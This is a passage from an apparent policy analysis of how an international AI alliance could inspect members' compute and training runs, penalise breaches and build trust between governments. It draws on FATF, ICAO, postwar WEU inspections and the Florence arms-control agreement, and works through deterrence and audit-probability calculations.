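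In the example, the member might reply that the 8,000 chips are now in a second data centre. Inspectors would go there and compare serial numbers. If the numbers matched, the inspectorate could close the case as a late notice. If the chips were not there, or the member refused entry, the head of the inspectorate would write a finding stating what the inspectors saw, what they could not see and how sure they were.

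Governments would then decide whether the finding showed a breach and how to respond. Arms control treaties usually leave that decision to governments because a penalty affects trade, defence and other matters outside an inspector's competence. Separating the inspection from the decision also helps keep the findings accurate. An inspector who expects a harsh finding to split the alliance has a reason to soften it, and a government that helps write the finding can remove whatever embarrasses an ally. The INF Treaty separated inspections from decisions about breaches.

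The WEU's agency blurred the two roles when one of its officials proposed an informal approach to France about the undeclared Mirage fighters. Such an approach spares governments an awkward decision, but then nobody rules on whether the omission was a breach.

### Two systems that grade states

Two international bodies already examine governments regularly, including friendly ones, and publish the results. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to set standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has its members evaluate one another. The current round began in 2024 and follows a six-year cycle, according to FATF (2022). Earlier rounds lasted ten years on average.

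A country sends in its information at least seven months before the visit and comments on two drafts of the analysis of its laws. The visit takes about 13 to 16 working days, according to the October 2024 edition of FATF's procedures. At the end, the team gives officials a written summary of its main findings.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe how FATF finalizes its reports. The team, usually five experts in law, finance and policing, has at least 27 weeks to finish its report, and outside reviewers comment on it. The report then goes to the plenary, the meeting of FATF's members, which has the final say over its content and wording. FATF therefore doesn't fully separate fact-finding from political judgement. Governments can change the finding itself, though they have to do so in front of the other members, who have the experts' version.

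The report grades a country's laws against 40 Recommendations and their practical effect against 11 outcomes. In 2022 Ireland was compliant with 17 Recommendations, largely compliant with 17 and partially compliant with 6, according to FATF's *Ireland's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022). Ireland's grade had just risen on one Recommendation, which covers the checks that lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses make on their customers.

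After an evaluation, a country has three years to correct its faults. If it doesn't, it automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern. A country with more serious weaknesses may go on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, normally after a year's observation. It then commits to an action plan and reports regularly on its progress. To leave the list, it needs a successful on-site visit and consensus in the plenary. The "black list" names countries that have done too little and are not cooperating.

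The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation safety. ICAO reports that its programme had covered 187 member states, or 97 per cent, by January 2025. The programme moved to continuous monitoring, which lets ICAO update a state's result between full audits (ICAO, 2025), and it has no fixed cycle like FATF's.

Auditors work through a list of questions on subjects such as pilot licensing and accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers, according to a glossary by the aviation software company Aviatize. ICAO publishes each state's score, and anyone can compare it with the world average.

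A state can give satisfactory answers to 95 of 100 audit questions and still fail the most important one, so ICAO has a warning separate from the overall score, the "significant safety concern". According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, the warning means that a state's supervision is inadequate, not necessarily that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. AI auditors would need something similar, since a laboratory could pass every check of its paperwork and still let one employee copy the model weights unsupervised.

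### What the grades have changed

Grey-listing imposes no formal restriction on payments, but foreign banks react to it by checking transfers more closely or ending their dealings with banks in the listed country. Early studies disagreed about how much this costs. Many used annual data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one announcement from other events that year. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2016 study by Collin and others that used monthly payment messages instead. It found 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments into listed countries, but no consistent change in payments out.

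*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, used machine learning to separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows. It found a large drop in inflows, which the law firm White & Case puts at 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and tested the effect of listing on inflows in two ways. They first compared a country's inflows in the quarters around its listing with the level they expected from its own economy and world markets. Inflows were lower than expected by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They then looked for a sudden change at the date of publication, reasoning that a country's other circumstances rarely change so abruptly, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list,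 only 40 to 70 per cent of the effect reversed.

Their highest estimate is about a third of the 2021 figure, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is the same in both papers. Banks may also act before the announcement, which would make the sudden change look too small. Some money may move to channels outside the data, such as cryptocurrency, which would make the total loss look too large.

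Lagarda and Verastegui also say that they measured financial flows and did not test whether listing reduces money laundering. An alliance can conclude from this work that a published grade may cost a country money, but not that the grade makes the country obey the underlying rules.

South Africa's ICAO audit score rose from 91.23 per cent in 2023 to a preliminary 95.12 per cent in April 2026, after its regulator had corrected faults, according to the law firm Deneys. The share of unsatisfactory answers therefore fell by almost half. But the comparison covers only one country and does not measure accidents, so it cannot show that flying became safer or that publishing the score caused the improvement.

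FATF's lists also affect some countries much more than others. Lagarda and Verastegui found the loss of inflows concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Such countries are also more likely to be listed. In the previous round of evaluations, 43 per cent of FATF members reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness, compared with 14 per cent of countries that belong only to its regional partner bodies, according to the trade publication AML Intelligence. Wealthy states can be listed too, and FATF has grey-listed Croatia, a member of the European Union. But the system puts the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign banks and bring those banks little business.

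### What an alliance can take away

Members of an AI alliance would have more to withhold from one another than FATF has, because they would share technology as well as a reputation. *Chips for Peace* proposes expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software. There are milder measures too, and all of them have drawbacks:

| Measure | What the member loses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan with deadlines | Staff time and some privacy | Does little against deliberate cheating |
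| Loss of votes | Its say over thresholds and budgets | The forbidden project can continue |
| No access to shared models or research | New results | It keeps any weights it has already copied |
| No new chips | Growth in its computing power | Existing chips still work, and suppliers lose sales |
| Expulsion | All the benefits of membership | The alliance's inspectors lose access too |

Expulsion is the most drastic of these and could leave the other members less safe, because the expelled state would no longer have to declare anything. It makes most sense against a member that has already stopped letting inspectors in. Suspension is easier to reverse. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, as the trade newsletter WTTL reported.

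A penalty also deters a member only if the member expects its partners to impose it. The earlier formula for deterrence can include this doubt. Let g be the gain from an undetected breach, P the penalty, and q the chance that the partners go through with it. If a member that the partners catch but spare neither gains nor loses, the detection probability has to be at least

g/(g + qP).

With g = 1 and P = 4, deterrence requires a detection probability of 20 per cent if a penalty is certain to follow detection. The required probability rises to 50 per cent if the member sees only a one in four chance that its partners will act, and to 71 per cent if it sees a one in ten chance. Better inspections can only partly make up for the partners' weak resolve.

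The United States would have good reason to expect a low q, because its partners could not replace the AI compute they get from it. They control some things it needs, above all TSMC's chips and ASML's machines. But if Taiwan or the Netherlands withheld these, its own leading company would lose some of its best customers, and Washington could respond by cutting off access to American models, as it did in June 2026. Each partner would therefore prefer that another acted first.

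One response is to make the first steps automatic, as FATF does when its three-year deadline passes. An AI alliance could agree that chip deliveries to a member pause whenever it leaves a request for clarification unanswered for five days. No government would then have to propose punishing an ally, and the member could end the pause by answering. The exporting country would still have to hold back the chips. Automatic penalties also suit clear failures, such as a missed deadline, better than disputed ones, because penalizing every alarm would punish honest members several times a year.

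Under reversed voting, a penalty takes effect unless enough members vote against it. In an alliance of 24 that acted by consensus, an accused member could block a penalty with its own vote. If blocking a penalty instead required three-quarters of the members, the accused would need 17 others to vote with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the same majority to block a challenge inspection.

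The World Trade Organization (WTO) has long used a stronger version, under which governments adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The United States stopped the process another way, by blocking the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few to hear a case. An alliance that adopts reversed voting should therefore also apply it to appointments and budgets.

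Graduated penalties start small and grow if the member does not respond. FATF has regular follow-up, then enhanced follow-up, then a review that can lead to listing. Partners are more likely to impose a small penalty than a ruinous one, so the member has more reason to believe they will. But escalation takes time. FATF can allow three years because banking laws change slowly, while the training run in the earlier example would be over in 29 days. For a suspected run, the first step would have to be a temporary halt while inspectors check, with no judgement yet about guilt.

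### A council of two

Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty whose enforcement articles show how such choices fit together. The treaty is meant for nearly every country. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which could later admit others.

Any member could raise a concern about another. If the answer did not satisfy the member that raised it, that member could take the matter to the council. The council could ask the technical body for documents, hold closed sessions with experts or order a challenge inspection, for which the host would have to give access within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the member at fault give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military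 strikes on data centres.

The council would make all these decisions by consensus, and the articles do not require a council member to stand aside when accused. Its two members, the United States and China, could therefore each veto an inspection of their own territory or a finding against themselves. A smaller member could complain about either country, but could not get a ruling against it without that country's consent. The smaller member also could not change the rules, because the council would adopt amendments by consensus and could ignore other members' suggestions.

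Members would also have unequal access to information. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing, while other members would depend on what the council or the technical body chose to share.

The rules on protective actions widen the gap. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could act without the council's prior approval if the action was necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try sanctions and other peaceful measures. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. If one of the two powers bombed a smaller member's data centre on poor evidence, it could block any council finding against it. A small state would have the same legal right to strike the United States or China, but little ability to do so.

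Leaving the alliance would offer a member little protection. It would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it appeared to be building superintelligence. These terms would constrain a middle-sized state far more than a superpower.

Scher and colleagues defend the design by arguing that it reflects where power over AI already lies and that a small council can change the rules quickly. The two powers would also watch each other through their own intelligence services, and each would have a strong motive to expose the other. An American-led alliance that copied the council would lack this advantage, because its one dominant member would have a veto and no equal rival inside the system looking for its breaches.

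Even the draft's short deadlines could be too slow to enforce its own limits. The cluster of 100,000 chips used in earlier examples would pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Even if a complaint were made when the run began, the accused member would then still have 29 hours left to acknowledge it. Stopping a run in time would therefore depend on inspectors and equipment already at the site, and the dispute procedure would mainly deal with the aftermath.

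### Honest mistakes and self-reporting

Some breaches will be accidents. Suppose a training run fails halfway, the engineers restart it from a saved copy, and nobody adds up the compute used in the two parts. The total passes 10^26 FLOP without the notice the rules require. The company finds the mistake a month later and has to decide whether to report it.

If it reports, it faces a certain penalty F. If it stays silent, it faces the penalty P with detection probability p, so reporting is the cheaper choice only when

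F ≤ pP.

If an alliance punishes reported and hidden faults equally, members have an incentive to hide faults whenever detection is less than certain. To remove that incentive when the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the penalty for a reported fault would have to be no more than a fifth of the penalty for a hidden one. If a member stayed silent, the alliance would also not learn that restarted runs tend to produce this error and could not warn other members.

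Under the draft treaty, members must report and halt any run they discover above the limits, and should provide secure channels for researchers who come across a forbidden method by accident. But the treaty offers no lighter treatment in return for reporting, and its definitions discourage it. Any unauthorised development above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, and that aim is grounds for protective actions. A government that reported a company's arithmetic error would have to trust the council not to apply that presumption.

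A member could abuse leniency by training a forbidden model on purpose, benefiting from it and then reporting it as a mistake. The alliance should therefore take away the gain even when it waives the penalty, for instance by having the developer lock the model away until the members have examined it. This remedy is imperfect because inspectors could not rule out another copy of the weights. The alliance should also grant leniency only when a member reports a problem before inspectors ask about it, and should stop granting it to a member that keeps making the same mistake.

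FATF's procedures ask countries to point out where they think improvements would help, but a government that does so candidly gives evaluators evidence for a lower grade, and a low enough grade can lead to the grey list. Follow-up can also be a burden. AML Intelligence describes countries with few specialists whose officials spend their time reporting on reforms instead of carrying them out. A small AI ally might have a dozen people who understand its data centres. If it reports an honest mistake, engineers on loan from another member would probably help more than a second round of questionnaires.

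## Whether regular audits build trust

Deadlines and penalties can keep a member within the rules, but its partners may still wonder what it would do without inspections. Supporters of regular audits hope that a long run of clean findings will remove this doubt. Sceptics reply that only governments that don't trust each other need audits, and that they will go on relying on them. The two sides disagree partly because people use "trust" to mean different things.

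Audits provide direct evidence only about whether a partner is complying now. A government that trusts a partner may also believe that the partner would comply if nobody were watching, which is what people usually mean by good faith. It may also be willing to depend on the partner, for example by keeping its own model weights in the partner's data centre.

Dependence sometimes comes before trust and may help create it. Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust*, suggest that people relieve the anxiety of depending on others by seeing them as trustworthy. Governments may do the same. A small ally that gets nearly all its compute from the United States would be uncomfortable concluding that the United States was cheating, so it might interpret an unclear audit finding too favorably.

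### What a clean audit should change

Suppose that the partners see a 10 per cent chance that a member is cheating. An audit catches a cheat 80 per cent of the time and wrongly accuses an honest member 5 per cent of the time. A cheat therefore passes with a probability of 0.2 and an honest member with a probability of 0.95. After one clean audit, the chance that the member is cheating falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3 per cent.

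For four independent clean audits, the partners replace 0.2 with 0.2^4 and 0.95 with 0.95^4, and the result is about 0.02 per cent. The answer changes a good deal if the audits are less independent or the cheating is somewhere else:

| Evidence | Chance that the member is cheating |
|---|---:|
| No audit yet | 10% |
| One clean audit | 2.3% |
| Four independent clean audits | 0.02% |
| Four clean audits with the same blind spot | About 2% |
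| Four clean audits, with half the suspicion about sites no audit reaches | 5.3% |
| Four clean audits, with all the suspicion about such sites | 10% |
| One alarm and no other audit | 64% |

Suppose an audit misses one cheating member in five. If the members it misses always use a method the inspectors cannot recognise, later audits will miss them for the same reason, and the partners will learn almost nothing from those audits. If the secret project is at a site that no audit reaches, a cheating member passes exactly as often as an honest one, so the partners should be as suspicious after a hundred clean audits as they were at the start.

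Confidence that a member is complying also fades over time. Suppose an honest member has a 1 per cent chance each quarter of starting to cheat, perhaps after a change of government. If it passes an audit every quarter, the probability that it is cheating settles at about 0.3 per cent after each audit. If the audits then stop, that probability rises to about 4 per cent within a year and 12 per cent within three years, which is higher than its starting level.

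Good faith is much harder to establish than compliance. Partners might initially see a 60 per cent chance that a member would comply without audits, a 30 per cent chance that it complies only because of them, and a 10 per cent chance that it is already cheating. After four clean audits, they could be 99.98 per cent sure that it is complying, but their confidence in its good faith would rise only from 60 to 67 per cent, because a member that complies only for fear of being caught passes as easily as a sincere one. Better audits make this problem worse. If they were so thorough that no member dared to cheat, every member would pass and none would know which of the others were sincere.

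### Volunteering for inspection

A member can give its partners some evidence of good faith by agreeing to an inspection that a cheating member would find too damaging to accept. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

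For audits, the condition can be put simply. Let c be what any member pays to open its laboratories, in staff time and exposed trade secrets, and let V be what it gains from its partners' confidence, such as access to shared models. A cheat also risks a loss L if the audit exposes it, which happens with probability p. Honest members volunteer and cheats stay away when

c < V < c + pL.

With c = 1, V = 3 and L = 5, a cheat will refuse the audit only if the chance of exposure is more than 40 per cent. If the chance is only 20 per cent, a cheat expects to lose 2 and gain 3, so it accepts, as honest members do, and its partners learn nothing from its acceptance. If an honest member's secrets are so valuable that c is 4, it refuses, and its partners cannot tell it from a cheat. A cheat might also close its secret project and then volunteer, which would make the alliance safer but would not show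 how the member would behave unwatched.

Kydd also applied the argument to states that build up cooperation in steps. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a version in which two states meet twice, with different amounts at stake. A benign state values mutual cooperation at 2 and exploiting a trusting partner at 1, while a hostile state reverses these values. Either type loses 1 if its partner exploits it, and both states get nothing if neither cooperates.

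Kydd defines trust as the probability, t, that the other state is benign. Let α be the stakes of the first meeting as a share of the stakes of the second. With these payoffs and t below one half, benign states cooperate at the first meeting and hostile ones do not when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

If the level of trust, t, is 0.2, the first meeting must matter between 40 and 67 per cent as much as the second. If it matters less, a hostile state also has reason to cooperate, at least some of the time, so that it can exploit its partner later for a larger prize. If it matters more, even benign states are afraid to cooperate. A suitable range exists however low trust is, but it shrinks quickly as trust falls. At t = 0.05 it runs only from 10 to 11 per cent, and governments that have to guess at one another's payoffs could easily miss it.

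An alliance that began with tours of a few harmless data centres would learn little, because a member that was cheating could host them without worry. But honest members might refuse if the alliance began by demanding access to everyone's model weights.

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory in a laboratory, with people playing the two states. As Kydd predicted, benign players identified one another best when the first round had intermediate stakes. But the effect was far smaller than the theory implies. Even after the most credible signals, players remained quite uncertain, and benign pairs often competed at a cost to both. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation substantially, although Kydd had argued that benign states could overcome it.

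Ordinary voters may be even harder to reassure. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment with a representative sample of Americans, found that people took another state's aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but doubted its reassuring ones. In the audit example, one false alarm raises the estimated chance of cheating from 10 to 64 per cent, and two clean audits should then lower it to about 7 per cent. A public with this bias would probably need many more clean audits, and some people would never change their minds.

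Accepting audits is also a weaker signal of a member's intentions when the member has no real choice. West Germany accepted inspection as one of the conditions for sovereignty and NATO membership, so its partners could infer little about its intentions from its consent. In an alliance that requires audits for entry, a member reveals more by going beyond the minimum, for example by opening a military cluster that the rules exempt. Even a strong signal reflects only the current government's intentions, and a later government may have different ones.

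### Whether checking destroys goodwill

Regular checks could also make a member less cooperative. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a game in which one player, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal. The principal could first set a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who did less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

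Whether control left the principal worse off depended on how high the minimum was. Suppose an agent would freely give 20 units but gives only the minimum when controlled. The principal then loses 15 units by setting a minimum of 5, but gains 5 by setting a minimum of 25. For an alliance, this suggests that a light, symbolic audit might cause as much resentment as a serious one and catch far less.

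Later evidence leaves the size of this effect in doubt. FORRT's database of replications lists one follow-up in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*. In 2012, Ziegelmeyer and others repeated the experiment four times and added an extension. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but FORRT classes the overall outcome as mixed.

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied a related danger in 2002, that people credit a binding contract for their partner's good behaviour. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* gives the example of two rival companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting process. If they rely on each other's word and both keep it, their chief executives come to trust one another. If they sign a formal contract, each assumes that only the contract holds the other back. Malhotra and Murnighan devised a game to simulate this situation.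 Robbins (2016) lists their experiment among several that found that constraints raise trust at first but undermine it in the long run.

A government that watches a partner pass twenty audits may reasonably conclude that the audits work but remain unsure whether the partner is acting in good faith.

Robbins argues that the effect of constraints on trust depends on how people explain good behaviour. Constraints raise trust strongly when people think that someone behaves well because of outside pressure. If he is right, audits should help most with a member whose compliance the others already attribute to outside pressure, and much less with a long-standing ally they already thought honest.

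The wording of an audit agreement can also affect trust. In *The Cognitive and Behavioral Impact of Promotion and Prevention Contracts on Trust*, Weber and Bauman compared contracts framed around achieving something with contracts framed around avoiding something. In their first experiment, people were more inclined to see a partner as benevolent when the contract was about achieving something. An alliance could present access to shared models as something a member earns by passing an audit rather than something it loses by failing, even though the terms are the same.

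Experiments on individuals are weak evidence about states because a government, unlike a participant in a game, has to satisfy ministries, companies and a parliament that may react to inspectors in different ways. Allies would also write the rules together and inspect each other, whereas in Kosfeld and Falk's game one player imposed a limit on the other.

Companies are a closer comparison, because they are organisations that deal with one another for years. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, notes that firms often rely on both contracts and relationships, and that scholars disagree about whether contracts crowd trust out. According to WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger found evidence that contracts and trust go together. This may be partly because firms that already get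 on well find it easier to agree on a detailed contract.

The laboratory findings probably matter most for cooperation that no rule can compel. An engineer who resents the inspectors can hand over only the logs they request and say nothing about a strange entry in the next file. A ministry can answer every question on the form but stop reporting its own mistakes. An alliance could check for this by counting voluntary reports before and after it adds inspection visits.

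### France and Germany, Argentina and Brazil

Historical cases involve real governments, but several things usually changed at once, so the effect of audits is hard to isolate. Raflik credits the WEU's inspectors with restoring trust between France and Germany, but the order of events supports this only in part. France agreed to German rearmament in October 1954, eight months before the inspection agency opened, so the agency's findings could not have influenced that decision. The prospect of inspections may still have made the agreement easier to accept.

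Close military cooperation also began surprisingly early. On 17 January 1957, the French and German defence ministers signed a secret protocol at Colomb-Béchar that covered all military programmes, including atomic ones. The agency had existed for only nineteen months, so France probably had reasons to cooperate other than the agency's first reports. Raflik says that when France later invited German researchers into its laboratories, it wanted to keep control over the work. France was willing to depend on Germany partly because it could watch German scientists up close.

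Other causes also helped build trust between France and Germany during these years. NATO placed German forces under allied command. The two countries had shared a market for coal and steel since the early 1950s, and in March 1957 they signed the treaties that created the European Economic Community and Euratom. Germany also wanted to show that it kept its promises, as Gerhold pointed out, and a government with that motive would have passed its inspections and won over its neighbours in other ways too. Germany's slow rearmament gave France less to fear.

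France and Britain offer a rough comparison. Both belonged to the same inspection system, yet Raflik finds that most conflicts within the agency came from their rivalry rather than from Germany's attitude. Inspectors also saw less of these two countries' most sensitive weapons than of any others. Perhaps trust grew where inspection was thorough, but governments that distrust each other also have more reason to keep inspectors out, and the WEU's history is not enough to separate the two explanations. The inspections probably helped France take a risk that it already had strong reasons to take.

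Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve with the return to civilian rule and the presidents' visits to each other's nuclear plants, before mutual inspections started. The inspections may well have protected that improvement through later changes of government. Neither country has ever stopped them, so nobody knows how much confidence would remain without them.

### The Florence Agreement

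The former Yugoslavia is a harder test because the parties had just been at war. On 14 June 1996, six months after the Bosnian war ended, they signed an agreement in Florence that limited their tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The parties were Croatia, the Yugoslav federation of Serbia and Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the two halves of Bosnia, each of which had its own army. After Bosnia merged its armies and Montenegro became independent, four states remained in the agreement.

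Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, describes how the checks work. Every December the parties exchange lists of their forces and of the places that hold weapons subject to limits. Each party must accept a number of inspections equal to 15 per cent of its inspectable units and storage sites, rounded up, and the parties divide the visits among themselves reciprocally. Inspectors can choose any declared site and keep their choice secret until they arrive in the country, but they need the host's consent to inspect an undeclared one.

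At first, outsiders closely supervised the process. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body that includes both Western states and Russia, appointed a representative who settled disputes over the text, and it sent assistants on inspections. OSCE's *300th mission and 600th inspection under the Dayton Agreement* (2008) gives an example from Zaluzani airport in Bosnia, where Germany and the Czech Republic supplied assistants to the inspectors, while the United States and Slovakia supported the hosts' escort team.

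Between 2011 and 2015 the OSCE handed responsibility to the parties. They abolished the representative's post and replaced the assistants with guest observers, who watch but do not intervene. The OSCE still keeps the records and helps organise meetings. Inspections continued after the handover, which suggests that the parties no longer needed an outsider to settle their arguments, though they still like to have one present. For the 13 inspections planned in 2024, OSCE states and staff offered 54 observers.

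The parties have been unusually persistent. Yugoslavia suspended its participation during NATO's bombing campaign in 1999 and resumed soon afterwards. The Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs' *The Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control* reports that no inspections took place in 2020 because of the pandemic. They later resumed, unlike the inspections under New START. OSCE's *Joint statement of the States Parties* (2026) counts 843 inspections in thirty years, plus 129 checks on the destruction of weapons. The parties have destroyed more than 10,000 weapons.

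There were about 50 inspections a year until 2008, and there have been about 14 a year since. The number of inspection sites also fell, from 254 to 78, so the decline is mostly due to smaller armies and is weak evidence that the parties have grown less suspicious.

Croatia and Montenegro are the most useful example for an AI alliance. They decided to keep inspecting each other after both had joined NATO, according to Djokic because they wanted to uphold the agreement. The two allies thus accept routine visits without treating them as an accusation, partly because the visits maintain a system that also covers Serbia and Bosnia.

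Djokic finds trust among the officers and diplomats who run the inspections. Some have done the job for more than ten years, and they meet constantly. Most of her evidence comes from interviews with these people, who have reason to speak well of their work, but the record of completed inspections supports their account. Some also told her that they avoid quarrels by taking an item off the agenda when they cannot agree on it.

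This trust has not spread far. Djokic could not establish that it extends to the rest of the defence and foreign ministries, and politicians have said little about the subject. One interviewee described a "hush hush" approach in their country, meant to avoid scaring the public with the idea of foreign soldiers checking the country's weapons. Ejdus (2020) concluded that the region's new arms purchases had not violated the letter of the agreement, but that heated rhetoric was eroding trust.

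Politicians occasionally use inspection results. In October 2017 a Bosnian deputy defence minister reassured worried members of parliament that Serbia and Croatia were still within their limits. His assurance covered present compliance, which inspections can show.

It is even harder to say whether the agreement helped keep the peace. All the parties hold far fewer weapons than the limits allow, perhaps because they cannot afford more. Between 2014 and 2023, Romania spent on average three times as much on its military as Serbia and 25 times as much as Bosnia. When a limit is so loose that nobody wants to exceed it, a state willing to cheat behaves the same as an honest one, so a clean inspection is weak evidence of good faith.

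Military technology has meanwhile moved beyond the original rules. Serbia has armed drones and Croatia ordered some in late 2024, but the parties have not agreed to count them. Police forces in Bosnia are buying armoured vehicles that mostly fall outside the limits. The parties have worked well together for nearly thirty years but have not yet reached an agreement on either problem. An AI alliance would have to revise its thresholds far more often.

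### Features worth copying

Reciprocity has the strongest support. The Florence parties inspect each other under one formula, as Argentina and Brazil do under theirs. In the WEU, the exemptions for Britain and France caused many of the disputes. A formula like the Florence one would suit an alliance of unequal members. A country with 200 declared data centres would receive 30 visits a year, and a country with four would receive one. The larger member could not complain of harassment, because the same rule would apply to both.

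Third parties seem to help most at the beginning. In Bosnia they joined both the inspectors and the escorts, so each side had a witness. They withdrew gradually over many years. An AI alliance could put engineers from an uninvolved member on both teams during its early audits. Finding an arbiter would be harder, because the members would want someone who understood frontier AI and had no stake in the result.

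Joint training is inexpensive and probably useful. Since 2001 a regional centre called RACVIAC has run yearly courses for the Florence inspectors. The parties take turns hosting and provide a military site for practice. Inspectors learn the same procedures and meet some of their counterparts before a real inspection. Members should avoid rotating inspectors too quickly, because that would waste this advantage.

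Partners cannot judge a clean finding unless the audit's methods are published. One clean result lowers a 10 per cent suspicion of cheating to 2.3 per cent if the audit catches 80 per cent of cheats, but only to 7.6 per cent if it catches 30 per cent. The Florence case offers little direct evidence on publication, since its parties have kept the process so quiet that Djokic found only two full copies of the agreement online, both out of date. She also reports that in March 2023 a Serbian newspaper insinuated that NATO was using Croatia to restrict Serbia's drones. Coverage like that could make officials less frank in meetings. A sensible compromise would be to publish the methods, error rates and final findings but keep the discussions private.

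Members can also allow voluntary disclosure. The Florence parties still notify each other when they scrap surplus weapons that no rule requires them to destroy, and Serbia has reported police vehicles that do not count towards its limits. A state that complied only out of fear would have less reason to do either. In the earlier example, four clean audits left the partners 67 per cent confident of a member's good faith. If sincere members were three times as likely as fearful ones to volunteer such information, one disclosure would raise that confidence to about 86 per cent.
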